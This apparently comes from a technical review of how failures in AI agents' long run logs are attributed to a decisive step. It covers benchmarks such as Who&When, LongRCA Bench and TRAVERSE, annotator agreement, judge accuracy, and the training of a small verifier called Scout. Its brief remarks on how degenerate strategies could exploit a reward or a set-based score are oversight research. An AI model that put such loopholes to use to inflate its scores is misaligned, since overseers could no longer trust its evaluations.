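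Three experts on AI agents divided the logs among themselves and marked every label they were unsure of. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's labels. The work took 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Much of the effort went into checking what the agents had seen. For example, if a web agent returned no answer, the annotator had to visit the websites to see whether the information was there.

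The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. When they voted on each other's uncertain cases, they disagreed on some before discussing them. Zhang and colleagues report no agreement rate for the remaining labels, because only one expert had labeled each log before the final check. Like the reviews in *Hard2Verify*, that check does not measure independent agreement.

### Three ways to search a log

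Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o search the logs by three methods. In the first, it read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step search, it read the log one entry at a time and stopped at the first entry it judged wrong. In the binary search, it chose the half of the log it judged more likely to contain the error, then repeated this on that half until one step remained.

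Each accuracy below is the average of four results, two for each kind of system (one with the correct answer provided and one without). The token counts cover only Magentic-One's logs.

| Method | Tokens per log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 17,106 | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 40.5% | 13.6% |

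The best results, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once takes the least computation because the model reads each entry only once. It also lets the model compare the agents' contributions, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble finding a specific detail in a long text. Still, on Magentic-One's logs, this method named a step within five steps of the labeled one 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the step-by-step search.

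The step-by-step search takes a lot of computation because the model rereads everything so far at each step. Reaching step 60 requires reading 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 entries. A single false alarm also ends the search. If the model wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, it has only a 37% chance of reaching an error at step 50. The model also judges each step before seeing what follows, so its verdict can't account for whether the agents later repair a mistake. The search is therefore better suited to finding the first error than the decisive one.

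Binary search cannot recover from a wrong choice. A 100-step log requires about seven choices, and a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will get all seven right only 21% of the time. After the first choice, the model also has only part of the log, which may not include the evidence of the error.

All three methods had close to 0% accuracy on the longest logs, those with 93 to 130 steps. Combining two of them helped somewhat. GPT-4o first read the whole log to choose an agent, then checked only that agent's steps. This named the right step in 12.3% of Magentic-One's logs and used about 149,000 tokens per log. The methods were more useful for counting each agent's failures across logs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One, which could help a developer decide which agent to improve.

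### Scores on Who&When in 2026

Newer models do much better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in *AgenTracer*, and Qi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 with a simple step-by-step search and with a new method that represents the run as a graph. The table shows how often each model named the right step without being given the correct answer.

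| Judge | Program-assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole log | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, whole log | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, step by step | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graphs | 55.2% | 29.3% |

With influence graphs, Claude Opus 5 also named the right agent in 71.2% of the logs from program-assembled teams and 63.8% of Magentic-One's. But the differences on Magentic-One's 58 logs are small. The graph method's 29.3% is 17 correct answers, one more than the 27.6% from a plain reading by Claude Opus 4.6. Scores on the other logs are higher partly because those logs are short. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing each score with a guess based only on where the labeled steps tend to fall.

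Errors seem easier to locate in runs by a single agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses a successor dataset, Who&When Pro, but leaves out the single-agent runs because models already find nearly all the errors in them.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the labels. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the raw logs and found that 26 of Magentic-One's 58 runs had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of the 25, the agent labeled as responsible was not the coordinator, and was most often the web-browsing agent. The labeled agent may well have made a mistake before the crash, but correcting it would not necessarily have prevented the crash, so the mistake may not meet the definition of a decisive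 error.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude read 88 of the Who&When runs and find the origin of each failure, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end. It chose the labeled step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. An earlier origin need not contradict the label, since a plan may contain a false assumption that another agent acts on several steps later. The 11 later origins conflict with the labels more directly, because in most of them the agents had repaired the labeled error and a different one caused the failure. Wang and colleagues checked those 11 cases by hand, but they have not measured how often human annotators would agree with Claude.

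### Correcting the step and rerunning the agents

Rerunning the agents can test a label directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this approach in AgenTracer to create labels without human annotators:

1. A model, DeepSeek-R1, receives a failed log, the error messages and the correct answer.
2. It proposes a small correction to the first step, without giving away the solution.
3. The agents continue from the corrected step.
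4. If they succeed, that step becomes the label. Otherwise, the process moves to the next step.

The researchers also inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, because they knew the inserted error had caused the failure. Together, the two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled logs, which were used to train a small model. In one log, the agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in a company's data. A web agent downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the mistake only became apparent at step 11. The trained model correctly identified step 2 as the source of the failure. Claude Sonnet 4 identified a coding problem at step 6 instead, though its answer noted that there might be a deeper cause.

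The search for the earliest successful correction can pick a step that is too early, because it stops at the first success and, as with Monte Carlo labels, a rerun can succeed by luck. A correction written by a model that knows the answer may also help the agents even if the original step was sound. *Before the Fall* addresses luck by comparing how often an agent fails from a given point with how often it fails from the start.

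*TrajAudit* uses reruns to check human labels. Its dataset, RootSE, contains 102 failed runs by coding agents, averaging 51.7 steps each. In a random sample of 30 runs, annotators corrected the labeled step without looking at the reference solution and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. Luck probably doesn't explain this, because even if uncorrected reruns succeeded half the time, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be about one in a billion.

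These corrections were enough to rescue the runs, but as *TrajAudit* acknowledges, this does not prove that each labeled step was the only cause. In the infant formula case, an agent that noticed the wrong date at step 11 and downloaded another file could also have rescued the run. A successful rerun also does not show that the labeled step was the earliest decisive error. To show that, the researchers would also have to correct the earlier mistakes and find that the agent still failed.

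Reruns may also fail for reasons unrelated to the correction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that flaws in a system's design could make a long run fail even after a valid correction, so they stopped their reruns three steps after the correction. Their test shows whether the agents' behavior improves in those three steps, not whether the agents complete the task.

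### Agreement in later datasets

Later datasets report how often annotators agreed on the decisive step, but they measured it under different conditions.

| Logs | Measure | Agreement on the step | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RootSE, coding | Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | Two annotators, before discussion |
| TraceElephant, mixed tasks | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 | Before discussion |
| TrajDebug, customer service | Fleiss' kappa | 0.91 | Annotators saw models' suggestions |
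| TrajDebug, coding | Fleiss' kappa | 0.674 | Same, and only runs where at least two of three agreed |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 0.64 means the annotators disagreed 36% as much as chance would predict. Some versions of alpha count a disagreement between neighboring steps as smaller than one between distant steps, and Chen and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

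Two annotators independently labeled every run in RootSE, with a kappa of 0.78. But the researchers had first reduced 500 candidate runs to 102. They removed runs with ambiguous tasks or unfair tests, and kept only those that failed exactly one test, because several failed tests can point to separate errors. The kappa therefore measures agreement on relatively clear cases.

TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' dataset of 220 failed runs, defines the decisive error differently, as the step where failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent approves it two steps later. The TraceElephant label goes to the fact-checking agent, since the run could still have been saved until then. Under the Who&When definition, the label would go to the agent that invented the fact, because that was the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run.

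For TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues had three people label each run, but first showed them the reason for the failure and suggestions from three models, which may have raised their agreement. The customer service runs are also fairly short, averaging 29.3 steps, and their agents must follow written policies, which makes many errors easier to recognize.

The coding runs average 119.7 steps. Qi and colleagues labeled 110 of them but discarded the 24 on which all three annotators had named different steps. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the remaining 86 runs. Counting the discarded runs, in which no pair agreed, lowers this to about 52%. This is closer to the 40.3% that annotators reached on logs averaging more than 150 steps. (The published kappa of 0.674 is also slightly higher than the raw agreement, which is impossible once chance is subtracted, so one of the two figures must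 be slightly off.)

A pilot study by Qi and colleagues suggests that people disagree about which error was decisive because they must judge what became of each error, which appears to be harder than judging whether a step was wrong. Three annotators looked for every error in 50 failed runs and then judged whether each one was later repaired, persisted to the end or had no effect. Kappa was 0.538 for whether a step was wrong and 0.378 for what became of the error. The runs contained an average of 7.6 errors that all three annotators had recognized, and the agents repaired 62% of the 331 that were not decisive.

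### Fuller logs and more selective reading

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this prevents developers from reliably identifying the cause in at least 21% of its logs. For example, a web agent's poor search might be its own mistake or the result of following bad instructions. In TraceElephant, which records both inputs and outputs, GPT-4o named the right step in 28% of runs when it read the full logs at once, but only 16% when it saw only the outputs.

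*TrajAudit* reduces how much of the log a model reads at first. The model uses the failed test to guess which part of the work went wrong. The system then hides most of the agent's tool output, keeping only code changes and text with words such as "exception" or "fail". The model can reopen hidden output if it needs more evidence. On RootSE, this method identified the right step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods.

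When *TrajAudit* was wrong, its answer was a step after the labeled one 81% of the time. It found only 19% to 26% of the errors in the first fifth of a run, but 54% to 57% of those near the middle. A flawed plan at the start can be hard to spot because everything after it is consistent with it, and the log never shows the agent switching from a correct approach to an incorrect one.

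## LongRCA Bench: annotators on agent runs of more than a hundred steps

The logs in Who&When average about 20 steps. LongRCA Bench, which a different team released in 2026, has much longer logs and also measures how often annotators agree. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs by agents working on five existing sets of tasks, and the agents made all the errors themselves.

| Source | Tasks | Runs | Average steps | Average steps after the decisive error |
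|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 128 | 287 | 215 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 42 | 272 | 187 |
| TravelPlanner | Trip planning | 685 | 166 | 66 |
| VitaBench | Customer services | 108 | 55 | 30 |
| WebArena Verified | Web browsing | 177 | 59 | 27 |

The runs average 156 steps. Half continue for at least 48 steps after the decisive error, and 28.4% continue for more than 100. Trip planning makes up 60% of the runs, so the overall results mostly describe that kind of work. The sources also divide activity into steps differently, so their run lengths are only roughly comparable.

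### A nightly price recorded as the total for two nights

In one run of 223 steps, a user asks for a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. Separate agents handle accommodation, transport, food, checking and overall management.

- Step 72: A search returns prices for several properties. It does not specify whether they are per night or per stay.
- Steps 73 to 77: In a single output, the accommodation agent records five properties and treats each price as a total for two nights. Step 73 lists one apartment at $483, and step 74 lists another, Lefferts Garden, at $317.
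- Step 83: The agent recommends Lefferts Garden and calculates that $172 will be left over.
- Step 86: The planner allocates the $172 to food and activities.
- Later steps: The checking agent approves the budget and looks at the accommodation again after the transport changes. The manager corrects a separate arithmetic mistake, which lowers the food and activities allowance from $357 to $257. Both leave the lodging total at $317.
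- Step 220: The final itinerary puts the traveler in Lefferts Garden for both nights.

TravelPlanner's prices are per night, so the lodging costs 2 × $317 = $634. With $596 for flights, the trip costs $1,230 before food or local transport. The reference label for the error is the accommodation agent at step 73.

Even with an error this clear, people could disagree about the step. Step 73 records an apartment that the final plan doesn't use, while the price that broke the budget first appears in step 74. Who&When tests whether correcting one step would have saved the run. That test favors step 74, because correcting step 73 alone would have left the $317 figure in place. A reader who chose step 74 would understand the error and still score zero for exact-step accuracy. The program that graded the run reported violations of common-sense rules but never ran its budget test, so the overspending,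 though a real fault in the plan, is not the reason the run officially failed.

### Rules for repaired errors and faulty instructions

The labeling rules leave out repaired errors and also cover faulty instructions, because in many of these teams one agent decides what to do and another does it. If the recipient carries out an instruction that contains the error, annotators label the instruction. If the recipient departs from the instruction or adds an error of its own, they label the recipient's step. If an agent that checks the work overlooks an error, the label stays on the step that introduced it.

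In one software repair run, for example, the diagnosing agent asked another agent to write a new parser for a list of installed packages, but mistakenly didn't ask it to connect the parser to the function that needed it. The label is step 27, where the diagnosing agent gave this instruction.

Annotators recorded the responsible role separately from the step, because the name on a log entry can mislead. In another software run, the labeled entry is logged under the terminal's name, but the terminal was only passing on the coding agent's report that the work was complete. A required configuration file was missing, so the annotators held the coding agent responsible.

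### What 310 pairs of labels show

The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, who practiced on 100 runs before the main phase. For each run they received the task, the full log and the grading result, and they recorded a role, a step and their reasons. To help them navigate the log, a language model summarized what happened in each part, with instructions not to judge what caused the failure.

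Most runs in the main phase had one annotator, but 294 had two or three who worked independently, which gives 310 pairs of labels.

| Pairs of annotators | Number | Same role | Same step | Within five steps | More than 20 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 310 | 66.1% | 40.3% | 50.3% | 38.1% |
| Pairs that chose the same role | 205 | 100% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 24.4% |
| Pairs that chose different roles | 105 | 0% | 3.8% | 17.1% | 64.8% |
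| Practice runs, all pairs | 296 | 53.7% | 24.7% | 37.8% | 46.6% |

Zhang and colleagues excluded invalid or poorly supported submissions, but they calculated agreement before anyone settled the disputes. Their figures therefore avoid much of the upward bias in Qi and colleagues' figures, which exclude the most disputed coding runs.

The advantage of roles over steps in annotator agreement is smaller than it looks, because there are only a few roles. If the 294 runs resemble the whole benchmark, chance alone would produce about 30% agreement on the role, which puts kappa near 0.5. Chen and colleagues found a similarly modest difference in TraceElephant, with an alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

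### Why the annotators disagreed

Zhang and colleagues did not sort the disagreements by cause, but the annotators were rarely choosing between neighboring steps. Of the 185 pairs of labels that marked different steps, only 31 were within five steps of each other. In 101 of the 185, the annotators also blamed different roles, and the labels in those pairs were a median of 42 steps apart. Many of the disagreements therefore seem to have been about which part of the team's work went wrong, such as the plan or its execution.

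Limited reading time is another likely cause. The logs average about 182,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words, which would take about two hours to read at an ordinary pace, but annotators typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run. They must have skimmed or relied on the summaries to decide what to read closely, and two people who read different passages can find different errors. But the shared summaries may also have steered them toward the same passages, and nobody has measured how often they would have agreed without the summaries.

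Annotators still disagree when they spend more time on each step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced AI engineers independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. The tasks came from the same collections as those in Who&When. On the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps, the engineers spent about 31 minutes each. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

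In and colleagues attribute this to different ideas of how the agents should have worked. An analyst who expects the agents to search the web first may blame a step that seems sound to an analyst who accepts starting with code. This explanation can't be separated from a difference in strictness, though, because an annotator who marks every small slip will also mark many steps that nobody else does.

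### From disputed labels to a single reference

Zhang and colleagues kept the label when annotators agreed exactly. Two experts settled the other cases by reviewing the task, the log, the grading result and the annotators' written reasons. A final check of all 1,200 runs removed 60 for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence.

This is 5% of the runs, whereas Zheng and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of solutions from ProcessBench. LongRCA Bench therefore keeps more of the difficult cases, but more of its labels depend on the judgment of two people. Another 747 runs had only one annotator in the main phase. If those annotators were no more reliable than those who worked in pairs, many of their labels would have been open to dispute, and only the final check could have caught the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many labels that check changed, and they caution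 that the agreement figures do not measure the accuracy of the final labels.

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building the tasks themselves. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses desktop tasks with a known correct value at every step. When an agent fails, software compares its run with those values to find where it went wrong, and people check the result. The researchers also repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes so each test case had only one root cause. The errors took a median of 17 steps to become visible. Overseers of ordinary work don't have a record of correct values to compare against.

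### Tracing a suspicious step back to its instruction

Zhang and colleagues also propose a method for finding the decisive error, based on the rule about faulty instructions:

1. Software divides the log into segments of at most 80 steps. A language model summarizes each segment and lists steps that may have caused the failure or shown its effects.
2. The model combines the summaries into an outline of the run. The system then retrieves the original text of up to 80 suspicious steps.
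3. If an agent that carries out or checks work wrote a suspicious step, the system adds the latest earlier instruction addressed to that agent. For other steps it adds the latest earlier instruction to anyone.
4. The model compares each step with the instruction and the task. It decides whether the error was already in the instruction or first appeared when an agent carried it out, then names a role and a step.
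5. Software checks that the role, the step and any quoted instruction really occur in the log. If not, the model gets one more try.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, this method identified the reference step in 24.1% of the 1,140 runs. The best existing method, in which several model analysts vote, identified it in 13.2%, and the three search methods from Who&When did so in between 3.4% and 7.6%. The new method identified the right role in 51.1% of runs, compared with 40.3% for always guessing the most common role in each source.

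Stronger models raised the method's score only a little. On a subset of 200 runs, 40 from each source, the method scored 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, the best result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.0% when it read the whole log without the method.

In a further test on the same 200 runs, the text the method retrieved included the reference step 63.0% of the time, but the method selected that step only 28.0% of the time. So in about half of its failures, it had retrieved the right step but didn't select it.

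The added instructions seem to help when the error lies in an instruction. In 41 such runs, accuracy was 51.2% with them and 24.4% without. In 39 other runs that contained instructions, accuracy was 28.2% either way. These groups are small, and over all 200 runs the benefit was only 3.5 points, which could be chance. The method's answers also varied when the researchers applied it three times to 30 logs, with any two attempts agreeing on the step in only 50% to 57% of the logs.

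### Reading a score of 24% when people agree 40% of the time

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their method led the ranking only because its answers happened to match the two experts' preferences. They rescored six methods on the 294 runs that several annotators had labeled. For each run, they picked one annotator's label at random as the reference, and they repeated this 10,000 times. Their method came first every time. Its average accuracy was 23.5%, close to the 21.8% it scored against the final labels on the same runs. But with the final labels, its lead over the next method was only 4.8 points on these runs, compared with 11 points on the full benchmark.

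The rescoring also allows a rough comparison with people. The method named the same step as a randomly chosen annotator 23.5% of the time, while two annotators named the same step 40.3% of the time. By this measure the method is clearly worse than a second annotator, but it is much closer to one than to a perfect score. When annotators agree only 40% of the time, even the best possible answers would match a randomly chosen annotator's label only about 70% of the time.

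That limit does not apply to the experts' final labels, which a very good judge could in principle match every time. But a judge that disagrees with those labels may have misunderstood the failure, or it may have chosen a defensible step that the experts rejected, like step 74 in the travel plan. Comparing individual annotators' answers with the final labels would show how well a person does on the same test, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

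A dataset can also avoid the question of what caused the failure by recording only the first mistake. Annotators did this for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), in runs of 20 to 200 steps.

### Three markers for one failure

Instead of choosing a single step, annotators can record how a failure develops. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, mark three points in each failed run:

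- the decisive error;
- the lock-in, after which the agent never gets back on track;
- the first visible sign that something is wrong, if there is one.

In one example, a coding agent has to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder in which the program Git tracks changes. At step 2, its command to enter the repository fails without an error message, and the agent assumes that it worked. By step 6, it has committed itself to the wrong folder, where it goes on to build the whole site. The first message that the folder is not a repository appears at step 23, when the agent tries to save the work in Git. The three markers are steps 2, 6 and 23.

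An annotator who had to choose one of these steps could defend the first or the second. LongRCA Bench's definition points to the first. TraceElephant defines the decisive step as the one where failure becomes inevitable, which is closer to the lock-in. Some annotators who seem to disagree may therefore be describing different stages of the same failure.

Zhao and colleagues applied the markers to 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps. The median positions were about step 7 for the decisive error, step 12 for the lock-in and step 16 for the first visible sign. The error and the lock-in fell on the same step in 39% of the runs, but in 239 runs the agent could still have recovered more than ten steps after the error. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the log so far, it flagged at most 8.7% of the failures before the lock-in.

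The lock-in is partly a matter of hindsight. It means that the agent did not recover, though recovery may still have been possible.

The two annotators agreed closely on the three markers, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94. But weighted kappa gives partial credit for nearby steps, and both annotators started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. The result shows that two people will accept much the same draft, so it can't be compared with the 40.3% for annotators who had to find the step themselves.

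### Sets of contributing steps

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, label every step that was wrong given what the agent knew, was never corrected and contributed to the failure. They do not require that correcting one step alone would have prevented the failure, because several errors can combine to cause it and annotators usually cannot rerun the agents to check. A failed search does not count as an error, but repeating the same search after it has failed does.

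A set of labels needs a different score. Precision is the share of the steps named by the judge that belong to the set, and recall is the share of the set that the judge names. If the label for the travel plan contained steps 73 and 74, and a judge named steps 74 and 86, precision and recall would both be 0.5, and so would their harmonic mean, the ordinary F1 score. The same answer would score zero against a single label of step 73.

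Yeh and colleagues trained a small detector on fewer than 100 successful runs. It learned how a model's internal activity normally changes from step to step, then flagged steps in failed runs that departed from this pattern. Its F1 was 0.44, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.26 for picking one step at random. The researchers acknowledge that an unusual step may not be a cause of the failure.

The test covered only 88 failed runs averaging 7.3 steps, so it is weak evidence about logs as long as LongRCA Bench's. The researchers labeled the runs themselves and discussed ambiguous cases, but did not report an agreement rate. Set-based scores can reward a judge for naming many steps. One version of the detector always named three steps, and at least one of them was a labeled error in 77.7% of runs. In a seven-step run with a single error, three random guesses would include it 43% of the time.

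In and colleagues preserve the disagreement among their annotators in the reference answer by ranking steps according to how many of the three engineers marked them. A judge scores well if it puts the most widely marked steps first. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made models look bad mainly by accepting only one step as correct. Their scores support this only in part, because even the best model was far from reproducing the engineers' ranking. A developer can still use such a ranking by starting with the steps that all three engineers marked.

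## TRAVERSE: frontier judges against a small trained verifier

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* presents TRAVERSE, a dataset in which annotators marked only the first error in each run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, to find the first error, and compared it with much larger models.

The researchers studied 2,518 single-agent runs: 1,851 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench (which they call computer use), 565 software repair tasks from SWE-bench, and 102 analyses of biological data from BixBench. TRAVERSE is a selection of 1,423 runs, 885 with an error and 538 without, and its runs average 31 steps. The published counts don't quite match, since the selection has 600 software runs and the full collection has only 565.

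### Wrong on the evidence the agent had

A step in TRAVERSE counts as an error if it meets three conditions:

- It changes something or commits the agent to a decision. Merely reading a file doesn't count.
- It is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and not only in hindsight.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The second condition can change the label. In the travel plan from LongRCA Bench, the search result didn't specify whether prices were per night, so an annotator for TRAVERSE would have to decide whether the agent should have checked.

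The third condition can't be meant literally, because agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contain an error. Rahman and colleagues explain that a later step can offset an earlier mistake, so the label marks an error that the agent may still recover from.

### Why the annotators agreed more often than in LongRCA

Two annotators independently looked for the first error in every run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained an error and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. In LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators named the same step only 40.3% of the time.

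Part of this gap could come from differences in how agreement was measured. Kappa is never higher than raw agreement, so converting LongRCA's 40.3% to kappa would not raise it. However, LongRCA contains only failed runs, while TRAVERSE's annotators could also agree that a run had no error. If TRAVERSE's kappa of 0.73 covers all runs, it implies that the annotators named the same step in roughly 80% of the runs where both found an error, and in about 63% of those where at least one did. Both figures are well above 40.3%, so differences in measurement explain at most part of the gap.

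The definition is probably not the main reason either. The step labels for the software and command-line runs build on two older datasets, *TRAIL* (2025) and *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). *TRAIL* has only 31 software runs, according to *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), so nearly all the labels must derive from *CodeTracer*. Its annotators started from the failing test and traced the failure back to the earliest decision that set it off, which is close to the decisive error. When two of them independently labeled a random 15% sample of the runs, kappa for the step was also 0.73. People can evidently agree on the origin of a failure in coding runs, at least when they have the reference solution and can enter the agent's working environment, as these annotators did.

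Having only one agent in each run may matter more, because annotators can't disagree about which agent to blame. In LongRCA, pairs of annotators who blamed the same role named the same step 59.0% of the time, which is much closer to TRAVERSE's figures. But those pairs may also have had easier runs.

The published evidence doesn't isolate the effect of length, because neither team reports agreement separately for short and long runs. Qi and colleagues found lower agreement on long coding runs than on short customer service runs, but the tasks also differed.

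It also can't show how much the annotators relied on existing labels. For the science runs, their screen displayed the correct answer and suggestions from language models, and they were instructed to check every step themselves. The paper does not specify whether the annotators of the other runs saw the labels from *CodeTracer*. If they did, some of their agreement may come from accepting those labels. Testing this would require a new sample labeled without such help.

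### Six frontier judges

Six large models read each run and returned the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if they found none. The table gives their exact-step accuracy on flawed runs and their F1 for detecting whether a run contained an error.

| Judge | Exact step, software | Exact step, computer use | Exact step, science | Detection F1, software | Detection F1, computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
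| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% | 65.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% | 63.7% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% | 42.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% | 64.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% | 65.0% | 82.4% |

No judge named the right step in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs, but the judges often came close. Counting answers within three steps of the right one as correct raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on software from 21.9% to 48.7%.

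The detection scores are much higher, but they use ordinary F1, on which a judge that called every run flawed would score 67.5% on software and 85.7% on computer use. Only GPT-5.5 beat that baseline on software, and the best score on computer use was only 2.5 points above it.

The judges also had different biases. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the flawed runs, but its precision implies that it rejected about 55% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 31.7% of the flawed runs and rejected about 17% of the sound ones. On computer use, GPT-5.5 approved about a fifth of the sound runs and Claude Opus 4.6 about half, which held their balanced accuracies to roughly 59% and 71%.

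The instructions may have lowered the scores on software. They defined an error as something that also "directly contributes to a wrong outcome" or prevents a correct solution. But agents solved the task in 72% of the software runs with a labeled error. A judge that saw the agent fix its mistake could follow the instructions, answer −1 and lose the point. This conflict should be rarer in computer use, where agents recovered from only 19% of first errors.

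Run length seems to matter, but it can't explain all the differences. Judges did best on science, where flawed runs average 12 steps. But all six did better on computer use than on software, even though flawed runs average 35 steps in computer use and 28 in software. The position of the first error fits the scores better than run length does. Its median is step 2.5 in science, 7 in computer use and 14 in software.

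Rahman and colleagues report that judges were furthest off on the longest runs within each domain, but their paper has a placeholder where the supporting chart should be. LongRCA Bench provides clearer evidence. When Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash read whole logs, it named the right step in 21.4% of the runs with up to 63 steps and in 1.9% of those with more than 220, though the mix of tasks also differed between these groups.

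The six judges are no longer the newest models, and recent work on locating agents' errors has used other datasets. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (October 2026) tested its checker on TRAIL, and *RecordRoute* (November 2026) used TraceElephant and CatchBench. Neither result shows how well newer models would do on TRAVERSE.

### Training Scout

Scout is a version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Rahman and colleagues trained it on software and computer-use runs in three stages:

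1. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each run together with the correct label for every step, and had it explain why each step was right or wrong. They kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched all the labels.
2. They trained Scout to reproduce these explanations for 1,904 runs, this time without seeing the labels.
3. They had Scout write four analyses of its own for each run, and used reinforcement learning to favor those whose verdicts came closest to the labels.

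The reward in the third stage had to deal with the fact that more than 90% of the steps are correct. Let Rc be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and Ri the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. If the reward were the average of the two, Scout could earn 0.5 on every flawed run by calling every step correct. The researchers therefore used the product. For a flawed run, the reward is

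r = 0.7 × Rc × Ri + 0.3 × V

where V is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains an error, and 0 otherwise. Calling every step correct now earns nothing. For a sound run, the product gives way to a score of 1 if Scout labels every step correct and 0 if it does not.

If a run has 25 correct steps and 5 wrong ones, and Scout misses only the first wrong step, then Rc is 1, Ri is 0.8, and the reward is 0.86. Scout would earn most of the reward without locating the first error, so the training favors finding wrong steps in general.

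The researchers then tested Scout on 258 runs held out of training, 133 of them flawed. It located first errors more accurately than the frontier models and had a better balance between false alarms and missed errors. The paper shows these scores in a chart but does not list them in the text. Only 51 of the runs were software repair, so the evidence is mainly about command-line work. Rahman and colleagues also report that Scout's ability transferred to the science runs, a kind of task that was not in its training data. Only 38 of those runs contain an error, so each one changes the accuracy by 2.6 points.

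### Finding errors or learning the annotators' conventions

Scout may have beaten the larger models partly because it had learned how these annotators label. It trained on 1,904 examples of their decisions, while the judges received only a short definition that didn't quite match the labels. For instance, the *CodeTracer* annotators marked a step as incorrect when they weren't sure, which Scout could learn from the examples but the judges' instructions didn't mention. The small models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained in mathematics likewise gained most on tests labeled like their training data.

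Scout's transfer to science is some evidence that it learned more than a labeling convention, because Rahman and colleagues' own annotators produced the science labels from scratch. But the annotators used the same definition of an error and had seen suggestions from language models.

Li and colleagues provide evidence that reading the log is itself difficult. Their system organizes a run into a tree, separating steps that only inspect files from steps that change something. GPT-5's F1 for identifying the wrong steps in a run rose from 18.8% to 48.0% with this system. The model wasn't trained on the labels, so learning the annotators' habits from examples can't explain the gain. However, the system's instructions also told the model to expect several wrong steps, which may have helped.

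Rahman and colleagues don't report either of two direct tests. One is to run Scout on logs that another team labeled under its own rules, such as those in RootSE. The other is to show the frontier judges some labeled examples before they start.

### Choosing among several attempts

The researchers can also check Scout's judgments against task results, which don't depend on annotators. When an agent attempts a task several times, Scout estimates the probability that each attempt is correct, and the researchers keep the attempt with the highest estimate. For the main comparison, they used runs collected by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), with five attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and about three at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks.

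| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
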